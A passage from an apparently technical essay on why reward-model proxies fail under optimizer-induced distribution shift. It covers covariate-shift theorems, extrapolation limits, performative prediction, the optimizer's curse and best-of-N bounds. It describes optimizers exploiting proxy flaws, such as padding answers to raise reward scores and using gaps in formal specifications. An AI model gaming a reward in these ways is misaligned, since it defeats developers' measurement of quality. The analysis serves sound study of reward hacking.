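λ is small in both worlds. If the even points are good, a classifier that labels everything good makes no new errors and gets 2% of past inputs wrong. If they are bad, a threshold of 0.97 makes no new errors and gets 1% of past inputs wrong. Covariate shift also holds, since no input has one label under P and another under Q. But the learner sees the same samples in both worlds, and because every new label differs between them, its two error rates add up to 100%. In one of the worlds, it therefore has at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more. The construction fixes P and Q before anyone chooses the learner, so even exact knowledge of both distributions wouldn't help.

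The threshold of 0.97 is also the best classifier in H for the past data, with an accuracy of 99%. It labels every new input bad, which is correct for all of them in one world and for none in the other. A common remedy is to reweight the past data to resemble the new inputs. Here that puts all the weight on the odd points above 0.99, which are good, so the learner now labels every new input good. Reweighting therefore corrects every label in one world but makes every label wrong in the other.

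The second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence are not enough either. In an example with 1,000 evenly spaced points, P produces the 500 odd ones, which are all bad, and Q produces the 500 even ones. Because the points alternate, the probabilities that P and Q give to any interval differ by at most 0.2%. The difference is no larger on the set of points where any two threshold classifiers disagree, so half the divergence is 0.002. The learner again can't tell whether the even points are all bad, in which case λ is 0, or all good, in which case it is 99.8%.

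Rules that alternate between odd and even points look contrived, because real preferences don't flip with every added comma. Ben-David and colleagues use separate points for simplicity, and note that giving each missing input a very small probability would not change the results. They also give a more practical reason to doubt covariate shift as a safeguard. If there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the past and the new data, and then any labels are consistent with covariate shift. For example, a chatbot almost never writes the same 500-word answer twice. Under covariate shift, identical answers have the same value, but a guarantee for new answers requires an assumption about how the values of different answers are related.

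### Learning a proxy and certifying one

In both constructions, Q concentrates on inputs that P rarely or never produces. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed that learning can be infeasible even when P produces every input at least half as often as Q does.

In a simple example, half of a large set of inputs are good and half are bad, with no pattern. P draws past inputs evenly from the whole set, while Q draws new inputs evenly from either the good half or the bad half. The learner knows this and only has to decide whether the new inputs are all good or all bad. A label on one new input would settle it. Without one, the learner has to wait until a new input matches a labelled past input, which takes a long time if the set is large.

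Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the resulting minimum. Suppose the learner must achieve an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If there are N possible inputs, the labelled and unlabelled samples together must contain at least

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N )

inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 800 for inputs described by 20 yes-or-no features, 800,000 for 40 features and 900 trillion for 100. Most of the sample can be unlabelled, which makes it cheaper but no smaller.

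Assuming smoothness reduces the number of inputs required, but the number is still too large in high dimensions. Redko and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and inputs with opposite labels are at least 1/L apart. This version replaces N in the formula with (L + 1)^d. If opposite labels are at least half a unit apart (L = 2), the minimum is about 190 inputs in 10 dimensions and 660 billion in 50.

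These theorems are about learners, which have to find a good classifier. Developers who already have a proxy only need to certify it, which can be far easier. If P produces every input at least half as often as Q does, the density ratio bound limits any classifier's new error to twice its past error. Suppose someone supplied a proxy for the patternless inputs and it passed 3,000 past cases without a failure. That sample would be far too small for finding such a proxy, but it would show with 95% confidence that the proxy's past error is below 0.1%, and therefore that its new error is below 0.2%, however many possible inputs there were.

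The bound is less useful for proxies with a high error rate on past data. A classifier that labels every input good is wrong on half of the past inputs, so the bound on its error rate for new inputs is 100%, even if Q draws only from the good half, where it makes no errors.

In other cases, certifying a classifier is harder than learning one. A learner that tosses a coin for each of the 500 even points will have an error of about 50% in either world. A fixed classifier that labels them all bad has an error of either 0 or 100%. Past data cannot show which, so they cannot guarantee an error below 100% even if the classifier is perfect.

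### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Engineers often make predictions outside the range of their data. If an engineer has measured how far a spring stretches under loads of up to 10 kg, she can predict the stretch at 12 kg by assuming that it is proportional to the load. That assumption rules out the possibility that the spring gives way at 11 kg. Her measurements could have shown that the stretch wasn't proportional up to 10 kg, but they can't confirm that it stays proportional at higher loads.

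Learning theorists have proved similar results for several kinds of structure. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, assume that the proxy f and the true objective f* are both polynomials of degree at most d. They also assume that Q is log-concave, as normal distributions are, and uniform distributions on an interval. Then

E_Q[(f − f*)²] ≤ C × M^(2d) × E_P[(f − f*)²],

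where C depends only on d, and M is the largest value of p(x)/q(x). This is the reverse of the usual density ratio. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q between 0 and 2, the usual ratio is infinite for half of the new inputs, but M is only 2. A more general version covers distributions with no inputs in common, such as uniform distributions from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3.

The result relies on the difference between f and f* also being a low-degree polynomial, which can't stay close to zero over a stretch of inputs and then suddenly jump. In the normal example with a shift of 3, the amplification factor was 90. For the same shift, the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most 3.3 if the proxy and the true objective are both straight lines, and at most 8.3 if they are quadratic.

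If the difference between a proxy and its target is a polynomial, the largest possible error outside the tested range rises steeply with the polynomial's degree. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than 0.01 for inputs between −1 and 1. By a classical result of Chebyshev's, its error at an input of 3 is at most 0.03 if the difference is a straight line and 0.17 if it is quadratic. For degree 5 the limit is about 34, and for degree 10 it is over 200,000.

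Past data can show that a fitted polynomial's degree is too low, if the true values visibly bend away from the curve, but not that it is high enough. A tenth-degree term with a coefficient of 0.001 changes the values by at most 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1, which noise would easily hide, but it adds about 59 at an input of 3. This is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call "model insufficiency."

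Polynomials also lose their rigidity when the inputs are yes-or-no features. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example in which features are coded as −1 or 1, and the first feature was −1 in all past data. If the proxy differs from the true objective by x₁ + 1, its error on past data is zero, but it is off by 2 whenever the first feature is 1. Their theorem for such inputs requires that no single feature has much influence on the difference between the proxy and the true objective. We can't check this from past data for a feature that never varied. For example, if labellers never saw an answer with invented citations, we can't tell from their choices whether the reward model treats invented citations as people would.

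*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) allows arbitrary curves but restricts how features combine. In the simplest case, an input's value is a sum of contributions, one from each feature. Each feature on its own must have about the same distribution under P and Q, but the combinations can be very different. The features' covariance matrix must also be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly a linear combination of the others.

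For example, suppose people rate a plain answer 2, an answer with a worked example 5 and an answer with a diagram 4. If the contributions add up, an answer with both should get a 7, even if nobody has ever rated one. But if the diagram only repeats the worked example, people might rate the combination 5. Developers can check two of Dong and Ma's conditions without new labels, by comparing each feature's distribution in old and new inputs and by calculating the covariances. They need additivity to predict ratings for combinations missing from the past data, but they can't check it for those combinations.

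An optimizer is also likely to violate the condition on individual features. If an additive proxy gives extra points for worked examples and diagrams, the highest-scoring answers have both, so selecting them makes each feature more common. The theorem is better suited to a change that recombines familiar features than to a search that shifts them all in the same direction.

A neural network's design partly determines what it predicts outside the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied feedforward networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. They trained these networks on curved functions and followed the predictions outwards from the origin. Soon after leaving the training range, the predictions became almost straight lines, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of their variation.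 Xu and colleagues proved that predictions become linear in this way for two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width.

Such a network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true function is also close to linear in each direction. In the experiments, the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions when the training data extended in every direction from the origin, but their errors were much larger when one feature was constant in the training data or some features had only positive values.

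Kalavasis and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 20 and a six-layer ReLU network to a wavy function of two variables, using data from a small rectangle. They then plotted both fits over a much larger square. The polynomial followed the true function over a significant part of the unseen area, while the network failed completely there. Neither model class contains the true function, so the polynomial did better only because it extrapolates in a way that happened to suit this function.

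Xu and colleagues' result describes the proxy, and the true objective may behave differently. Suppose people like longer answers up to 800 words and then lose patience, but none of the labelled answers is longer than 600. A network that extrapolates linearly would keep raising the score with length, so an optimizer would favor longer answers even past 800 words. Reward models are transformers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they also score answers outside the range of their data, and labels from inside that range can't show whether people's preferences match those scores.

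If developers know the form of the true function, they can build it into the network. Xu and colleagues did this for problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The standard algorithm repeatedly adds the lengths of connections and takes the minimum. A network with the minimum built in only has to learn the additions, which are linear, so it can handle graphs larger than those it trained on. Developers have reason to trust it on larger graphs because they know the algorithm, but nobody knows an equivalent for human preferences.

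Past data can give information about a function slightly beyond the range of recorded inputs if noise shifts the input before the function acts on it. *Engression* (2023) makes this assumption, whereas in most statistical models noise affects the outcome after the function has acted. If recorded inputs go up to 10 and the noise moves them by up to 1, some of the outcomes recorded at 10 are really values of the function at 11. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses the same noise structure for combinations of features. Analysts can partly test this assumption on past data, because it implies that outcomes vary more where the function is steep. But the data give no information about the function beyond the farthest input the noise can produce.

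### When accuracy carries over anyway

Results for image classifiers are more encouraging than the impossibility theorems. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many models on familiar and shifted data, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and new versions of standard image collections. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were nearly always more accurate on the shifted data. The relationship held across network designs, training set sizes and training times, and was more precise than domain-adaptation theory would suggest.

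The correlation between models' accuracy on old and new data is good evidence for choosing the model with the best past accuracy when the shift resembles the ones in the study. But it doesn't establish how accurate that model will be. Two models that score 90% and 95% on old data could score 85% and 91% on new data, or 40% and 50%, and either result would fit a rising line. Finding the line requires testing at least some models on labeled data from the new distribution. The correlation was also weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a collection of tissue slides.

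The correlation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data can even become negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when noisy labels are combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A flexible model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to irrelevant features. This may do little harm on familiar data but a lot of harm once those features change, so the models that fit the old data best can be the worst on the new. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on new data under such conditions. Preference data also has noisy labels, as disagreement among labellers shows, and text has many irrelevant features.

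There is another reason to doubt that the pattern holds for inputs picked by an optimizer. In the image comparisons, all models faced the same shifted data, but an optimizer gives each proxy its own new distribution, made up of inputs that the proxy scores highly.

Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1. Proxy A wrongly scores 2% of inputs as 0, proxy B wrongly scores 0.1% of them as 1.5, and both are otherwise exact. B is more accurate on past data, and it stays more accurate under any shift that is unrelated to the errors. But if someone draws 10,000 inputs and keeps the one with the highest score, they will get a truly excellent input using A and almost certainly one of the errors using B. This is because a count of past errors doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but choosing the highest score favors overestimates.

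The correlation might still hold if more accurate proxies also tended to have fewer and smaller overestimates. That is plausible for mild selection among ordinary inputs, but the image experiments didn't test it.

### Evaluators that are correct on every input

Some evaluators need no assumption about the new distribution. One example is the kernel of Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the kernel is correct and the rules are sound, every statement with an accepted proof follows from the axioms.

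The kernel's guarantee applies to all possible proofs, including ones unlike any that a person has written. The rate of false acceptances is zero at every input, so it remains zero when multiplied by a density ratio. An optimizer can therefore search through billions of candidates for one that the kernel accepts without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee comes from reasoning about the kernel and doesn't depend on a sample of past proofs. Rejection doesn't show that a statement is false, since the proof may be a flawed attempt at a true statement. The guarantee also depends on the kernel having no bugs, which is one reason to keep the kernel small and to check important proofs with a second, independently written program.

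Suppose an AI system produces a Lean proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. The system's record on easier problems would be weak evidence that the proof is correct, since those problems may have needed different arguments. The check by Lean's kernel doesn't depend on that record or on the proof resembling earlier ones.

The formal statement may still differ from what the mathematicians meant. The kernel checks a proof against the definitions it receives, and these can differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from the natural number 3 gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0 by convention. A careless statement may be true only because of such a convention. Its conditions may also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows and the theorem is empty.

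Rewarding an optimizer for proving formal statements does not discourage it from using these gaps, which may offer the easiest proofs. Software has the same problem. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

People can look for such mistakes before the search begins by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. Specialists can compare the formal version of a well-known conjecture with a statement they have worked with for years. There is no accepted formal statement of what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers train a reward model on examples.

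## Is the shift that an optimizer causes really covariate shift?

Most of the bounds above assume that an input keeps its true value when an optimizer makes it more common. Protein engineers have good reason to assume this. They measure a property such as brightness in known proteins, fit a model to the measurements, and search for sequences with higher predicted values. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that nature determines the property of any given sequence. The search changes which sequences the engineers test, but not how any of them behaves.

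The assumption also holds for a chatbot if the input includes both the prompt and the complete answer, and the true objective is a fixed function of the two. The same answer to the same prompt is then as good after training as before. But people often describe inputs by less than the full text, and the true objective isn't always fixed.

### Padding short answers

Suppose labellers have judged 100 past answers, half of them long and half short. A proxy that rates every long answer good and every short one bad matches their judgments on 75 of the answers. An optimizer then learns to pad every short answer with filler that makes it long without changing its quality.

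| | Long and good | Long and bad | Short and good | Short and bad | Good share of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before padding | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 80% |
| After padding | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

The share of long answers that are good falls from 80% to 55%, though no text's true quality has changed. If the input is only the length, this isn't covariate shift, because the same input ("long") is now less likely to be good.

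The density ratio bound then fails. In the past data, the proxy rated a bad answer as good in 10% of cases. Long answers are now twice as common, so the bound limits this error rate to 20%, but the actual rate is 45%.

If the input is the whole text, the shift is covariate shift again, because the relation between text and quality is fixed. The guarantee still doesn't hold, because the earlier model almost never wrote the padded texts, so their density ratio is enormous or infinite. If the input is only the length, there are plenty of past answers similar to the new ones, but the relation between length and quality has changed.

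*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives the general principle that covariate shift can hold for the full input and fail for features computed from it. It is guaranteed to carry over only if the input can be reconstructed from the features. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) relaxes this condition, requiring only that the features keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Features that lose some of this information may still be enough for particular new distributions. For example, if the optimizer had dropped the short answers instead of padding them, 80% of the long ones would still be good. Every new answer is long in both cases, so a developer who looks only at lengths can't tell whether the error rate is 20% or 45%.

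A model's features may even show no shift. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the label depends on an input's first feature, but the model keeps only the second. High values of the first feature are more common in the new distribution, while the second feature is distributed as before. P and Q are therefore identical on the second feature, and the amplification factor computed from it is 1. But if the label depends sharply on the first feature, the share of positive labels can rise from 50% to nearly 75%.

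The same problem can affect a reward model, even though it receives the whole text. Developers may rely on a finding such as "80% of past answers that scored above 2 were good", and the score is only a single feature of the text. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, as experimenters have often observed, padding lifts bad answers above 2 and the 80% figure no longer applies.

Loan applicants do something similar in a simulation from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), where a bank predicts defaults from features such as income and the number of open credit lines. Applicants change the features they can control to look safer, but their chance of defaulting stays the same. Everyone shifts a given feature by the same amount, so if each applicant closes two credit lines, someone who now has three is as risky as someone who used to have five. The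 bank couldn't solve this by reading the whole application form, because the form only partly records the circumstances that repayment depends on.

### Raters who change their minds

Raters' judgments can depend on more than the text they are rating. A rater may like a cheerful opening the first time but mark it down after the optimized model has used it in two hundred answers. This is concept shift, and it makes old labels wrong even for answers that the old model also wrote.

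Raters may also judge each text consistently but be less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Suppose they notice 95% of faulty arguments in short everyday answers but only 60% in long technical ones, which are more common under Q than under P. The relation between text and rating is fixed, so covariate shift holds for the ratings, and a reward model could in principle predict them perfectly. But if the true objective is sound argument, the ratings are worse evidence of it under Q.

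Methods that correct for a shift usually assume that such problems don't arise. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide the probability of a labelled pair of answers under the current language model by its probability under the original one. Both probabilities include the chance that a rater prefers the first answer, so they cancel it. That step is valid only if raters would judge the same pair the same way throughout training.

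### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. More generally, deploying a model can change both how often inputs occur and what outcomes follow from them, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains.

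In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, using the model changes the outcomes but not the features. The model predicts the toss of a biased coin from a feature that is either +1 or −1. Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone uses the model, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the feature is +1, so the model learns to predict a 70% chance of heads. Suppose also that once the model is in use, each percentage point by which its prediction exceeds 50% raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the true chance to 74.8%, and further rounds bring both toward 75%.

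At 75% the model is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. But it doesn't have the lowest possible error. A model that predicts 83% raises the true chance of heads to only 77%, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Pushing the coin towards heads makes the outcome easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggerated forecast adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which reduces error by finding patterns in the data, from steering, which reduces it by making outcomes more predictable. Low error on new data therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned more about the world.

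The feature is +1 just as often before and after, so P and Q are the same and every measure of the shift in inputs is zero. In this example, the influence makes the model more accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law, and self-fulfilling forecasts support that warning.

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case where a model's influence on outcomes ruins its accuracy because the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, as if drivers avoided every road with a forecast traffic jam and crowded onto the others. Each retrained model makes no errors on the data from its predecessor but is always wrong once in use, so retraining swings back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes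 in the model.

A chatbot's answer to a factual question has little effect on whether the answer is true. Perdomo and colleagues' example of recommendations that shape preferences is closer to the problem a reward model could face. If people come to like what a system keeps showing them, a record of their earlier preferences is out of date even for familiar inputs.

### When covariate shift does no harm

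Even when the relation is fixed and the inputs change, a fitted model may not suffer. The theory in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* depends on whether the model is correctly specified, which means that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation exactly. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation. Let the model assign probability p_θ(y|x) to outcome y, let the loss be −log p_θ(y|x), and let θ* be the true setting. At any input x,

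expected loss of θ − expected loss of θ* = KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0.

Since θ* is best at every input, it is best on average under P, Q and any other distribution. A developer who finds θ* with data from P has also found the best setting for Q. Finding it requires enough data, and past inputs that vary enough to determine every parameter.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) derives the error that remains with a finite sample. For a correctly specified linear regression on d independent features with variance 1, the excess error on new inputs is proportional to (s² + d)/n, ignoring constants and a logarithm, where s is the combined shift and n is the number of past cases. The result holds only when n is large enough. In the earlier example, where 900 features each moved by 0.1 and the amplification factor was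 90, the shift raises the numerator from 900 to 909, or 1%.

The two results differ so much because the amplification factor allows the proxy's errors to lie anywhere, while a correctly specified linear model can be wrong only by small errors in its slopes. Ge and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, no method beats the ordinary, unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

Researchers disagree about how often models are misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are so flexible that they are approximately well specified. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, had already answered a similar argument. A very flexible model needs a lot of data to keep its variance down, so in practice developers have to limit its complexity. If they choose the limit by testing on held-out past data, they get the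 limit that suits the past distribution P. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, consider a learned proxy "almost certain to be misspecified" in a design problem.

"Approximately" is a weak assurance when an optimizer causes the shift, because a difference too small to notice under P can be large under Q, as with the tenth-degree term in the previous section.

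### A reward model that more old data cannot fix

Suppose an answer's true value is x − 0.2x², where x is its length on the scale used earlier, with mean 0 and variance 1 under P. The value peaks at x = 2.5 and then declines. If the proxy has to be a straight line, the best fit under P has a slope of 1, so the proxy scores longer answers higher. After a shift of 3, most answers are past the peak and the best line has a slope of −0.2. Even unlimited data from P would still give a slope of 1. An optimizer that follows the line fitted under P from x = 0 to x = 5 raises the proxy by 5 points, but the true value is 0 at both lengths.

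Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models in general. Let θ_old be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs of answers from the original language model, and θ_new the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current one. More comparisons from the original model bring the fitted parameters closer to θ_old. On the current model's answers, θ_old can't have a lower expected loss than θ_new, by the definition of θ_new, and it generally has a higher one once the language model has changed. The fit is therefore "inconsistent", meaning it doesn't approach the right value however much data it uses. Training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training steps.

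The argument depends on Ackermann and colleagues' assumption that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, and the data were rich enough to identify it, θ_old and θ_new would coincide. The argument doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it could be small if the policy moves little or the reward model is nearly right.

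They illustrate the effect with a task in which each action is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a network with one hidden layer of four units. It ranked pairs of actions well near the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. To address this, they retrain the reward model with more weight on old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output.

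### When the old data choose the new inputs

Ordinary covariate shift treats Q as independent of the past data. An optimizer's Q isn't, because the optimizer follows a proxy that developers fitted to those data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

1. Past inputs are independent draws from P, and each gets a label from the fixed relation between inputs and labels.
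2. The resulting data set determines a new input distribution, for example through a model fitted to it and a search for high predictions.
3. A new input comes from that distribution, and its label comes from the same fixed relation as before.

The dependence adds a source of error that can appear even when the inputs are not unusual. Suppose 100 proteins are equally bright, and an engineer measures each one with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Her model memorises the measurements, and she picks the protein with the highest prediction. On average, that prediction is 2.5 too high, because she has picked the protein whose noise raised its measurement the most. If she repeated the study many times, she would pick each protein equally often, so the chosen proteins would have the same distribution as the past ones.

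The model's error on its own training data is zero, so multiplying it by an amplification factor still gives zero. To get a usable number, the engineer needs data that played no part in fitting the model or choosing the protein. Fannjiang and colleagues show that holding out such data restores ordinary covariate shift, because the held-out data and the new inputs are independent once the model is fixed. With these independent measurements, the engineer might find that the model's root-mean-square error is about 1. The chosen protein is 100 times as likely under Q as under P, so the amplification factor is 10, which gives a loose but valid limit of about 10 on the error.

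The split leaves less data for fitting, and the dependence returns if the engineer uses the held-out results to decide how far to optimize. Fannjiang and colleagues also construct prediction sets that allow for the dependence without a split. The dependence matters more the further a single past case can alter Q. One lucky measurement can decide the choice when a model memorises its data, but it barely affects a simple model fitted to thousands of cases.

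Held-out data from before the optimization don't help if the relation between length and quality changes. If the optimizer pads short answers, those data will still show that 80% of long answers are good.

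## How fast does selection by the proxy use up its guarantee?

In the protein example, the engineer's prediction was too high even though the protein she chose was as ordinary as the rest. Choosing the highest score favours overestimates, even among inputs like the past ones. With more candidates, the winner also comes from further out in the tail of P, where a test has few or no cases. The overestimate from choosing the highest score grows only slowly as candidates are added, but the move into the tail can quickly make a proxy unreliable even if it tested well.

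### Overestimates among ordinary inputs

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes what happens when people choose the alternative with the highest estimated value. In its simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is off by normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect its true value to fall 0.85 below the estimate.

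The curse is weaker when one alternative is clearly better. If the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07, and the best alternative is chosen 98% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). A simulation error had made most of the numbers in their original paper too low (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example).

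The curse worsens slowly as the number of candidates grows. The highest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to study selection by a reward model. The average is 2.5 for the engineer's 100 proteins, 3.2 for 1,000 draws, and 4.9 for a million.

The curse inflates expectations, but it doesn't by itself make selection harmful. If true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, the averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the selected candidate is better on average even though its score overstates its true value by more.

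Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In this example, it halves every score's distance from the average, which makes the expectations correct but doesn't change the winner. The correction can change the winner if some estimates are noisier than others. A score of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks only to 1. To apply the correction to a reward model, developers would need to know how large the model's errors are among the highest-scoring outputs, and past data contain few such outputs.

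### How best-of-N changes the distribution

Best-of-N is the simplest way to optimize a language model's output against a reward model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The language model stays the same, so P is the distribution of its ordinary answers and Q is the distribution of the returned answers.

Let u be the share of ordinary outputs that score below a given output. If no two outputs have the same score, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under P. The winner has a rank below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density ratio:

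w(u) = N u^(N−1).

With N candidates, the ratio is N at the very top of the proxy's ranking and falls quickly below it. When N is 16, an output of median rank is 0.0005 times as likely after selection as before. Half of the selected outputs come from the top 4.2% of ordinary outputs when N is 16, the top 0.7% when N is 100, and the top 0.07% when N is 1,000.

The average density ratio under Q is the integral of w² from 0 to 1, which is N²/(2N − 1). The amplification factor is its square root:

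√(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) = N/√(2N − 1).

The factor is 2.9 for 16 candidates, 7.1 for 100 and 22 for 1,000, or roughly √(N/2) for N candidates. The formula doesn't depend on what the scores measure or how accurate they are, so developers can calculate the factor before drawing any outputs.

The KL divergence grows much more slowly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of log N − 1 + 1/N, which the divergence equals when no scores tie. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises it from 3.6 to 5.9 nats, while the amplification factor triples. Even so, best-of-N has an unusually small factor for its KL divergence. With about 245 candidates, the divergence is 4.5 nats, the same as for the normal distribution shifted by 3, but the factor is 11, compared with 90 for the shifted normal. No distribution with that divergence can have a factor below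 9.5.

### A flaw in one output per thousand

Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary outputs is worthless but gets a score near 1, above all the others, and the proxy is exact everywhere else. Best-of-N returns a worthless output whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. On past data, the proxy's error is 0.1% and its root-mean-square error is √0.001, or 3.2%.

| Candidates (N) | Amplification factor | Chance of returning a worthless output | Bound from largest density ratio | Bound from amplification factor |
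|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.9 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 9.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 63% | 100% | 71% |

With N candidates, the largest density ratio is N, so the error after selection is at most N times the past error. This bound is almost exact for small N but too loose to be useful at 1,000. The bound Tang and colleagues use for reward models, which is based on the amplification factor, is loose at 16 candidates but close to the actual error at 1,000.

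By the rule of three, a test with no failures in 3,000 past cases is consistent with this flaw. After a clean test of n cases, selection among N candidates can still return a failure with a probability of almost 3N/n. To keep that probability below 1%, developers need about 300 clean test cases per candidate, which is 4,800 for best-of-16 and 300,000 for best-of-1,000.

### Which errors selection finds

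The damage depends on where the proxy ranks the worthless outputs. If they are spread evenly over all ranks, best-of-N returns one 0.1% of the time for any N. If they are in the middle of the ranking, best-of-N almost never returns one with 16 candidates. If they are just below the top 1%, the chance is 1.4% with 16 candidates and 3.5% with 100, but only 0.003% with 1,000, because some better output then nearly always outscores them. Only worthless outputs at the very top become more likely to be returned as N keeps growing.

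Overestimates end up there because the optimizer selects only by score, and an output can score high by being good or by being overrated. Good outputs become rarer as the required quality rises. In the example with normal noise, going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raised the winner's true value by only 0.5. A badly overrated output wins whenever it is among the candidates, regardless of its quality.

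The worst errors are also rare, for two reasons. Developers are likely to notice and correct common errors, since an error in 1 of 10 outputs would appear about 300 times in a test of 3,000 cases. Rare errors can also be larger for the same past mean-square error. A mean-square error of 0.001 allows the proxy to overrate 1 in 10 outputs by 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 by the full 1. With 16 candidates, the average loss is 0.08 from the common, mild flaw and 0.016 from the rare, severe one. With 1,000 candidates, the losses are 0.1 and 0.63. With N candidates, the loss is always greatest when the share of flawed outputs is slightly above 1/N, so the most damaging flaws become rarer and more severe as N grows.

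This also explains why normal noise did so little harm. With 1,000 candidates and a root-mean-square error of 1, the amplification bound allows an average overestimate of up to 22, but pure normal noise produces only 3.2. To reach 22, the errors must be concentrated at the top of the ranking, with sizes proportional to the density ratio N u^(N−1).

### A limit for every selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. They fix a prompt and let ε² be the reward model's mean-square error on the starting model's outputs. A method's regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of a comparator, some better distribution of outputs used as a benchmark.

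The comparator's coverage C is the density ratio between the comparator and the starting model, averaged over the comparator's outputs. If C is 1, the starting model produces these outputs as often as the comparator does. If C is large, the starting model rarely produces them, so the past test provides little evidence about them.

Huang and colleagues proved that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible for the starting model, there is a case in which

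regret ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²).

With the example's mean-square error of 0.001, this is 0.06 for a coverage of 64 and 0.25 for a coverage of 1,000. More computation cannot reduce it, because the missing information is about the true reward.

In the proof, the reward model gives every output the same score, so its scores can't guide the choice between them. If a method moves far from the starting model, it may favour outputs with lower true reward and do worse than if it had stayed put. But if it stays close, it may miss higher true reward on outputs that the starting model rarely produces. Both possibilities are consistent with the reward model's past error.

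The theorem implies that each method does badly on some task, but not necessarily on every task. It also sets a standard for methods that use only the old reward model, and Huang and colleagues give a pessimistic algorithm that meets it up to a constant factor.

### Why there is a best number of candidates

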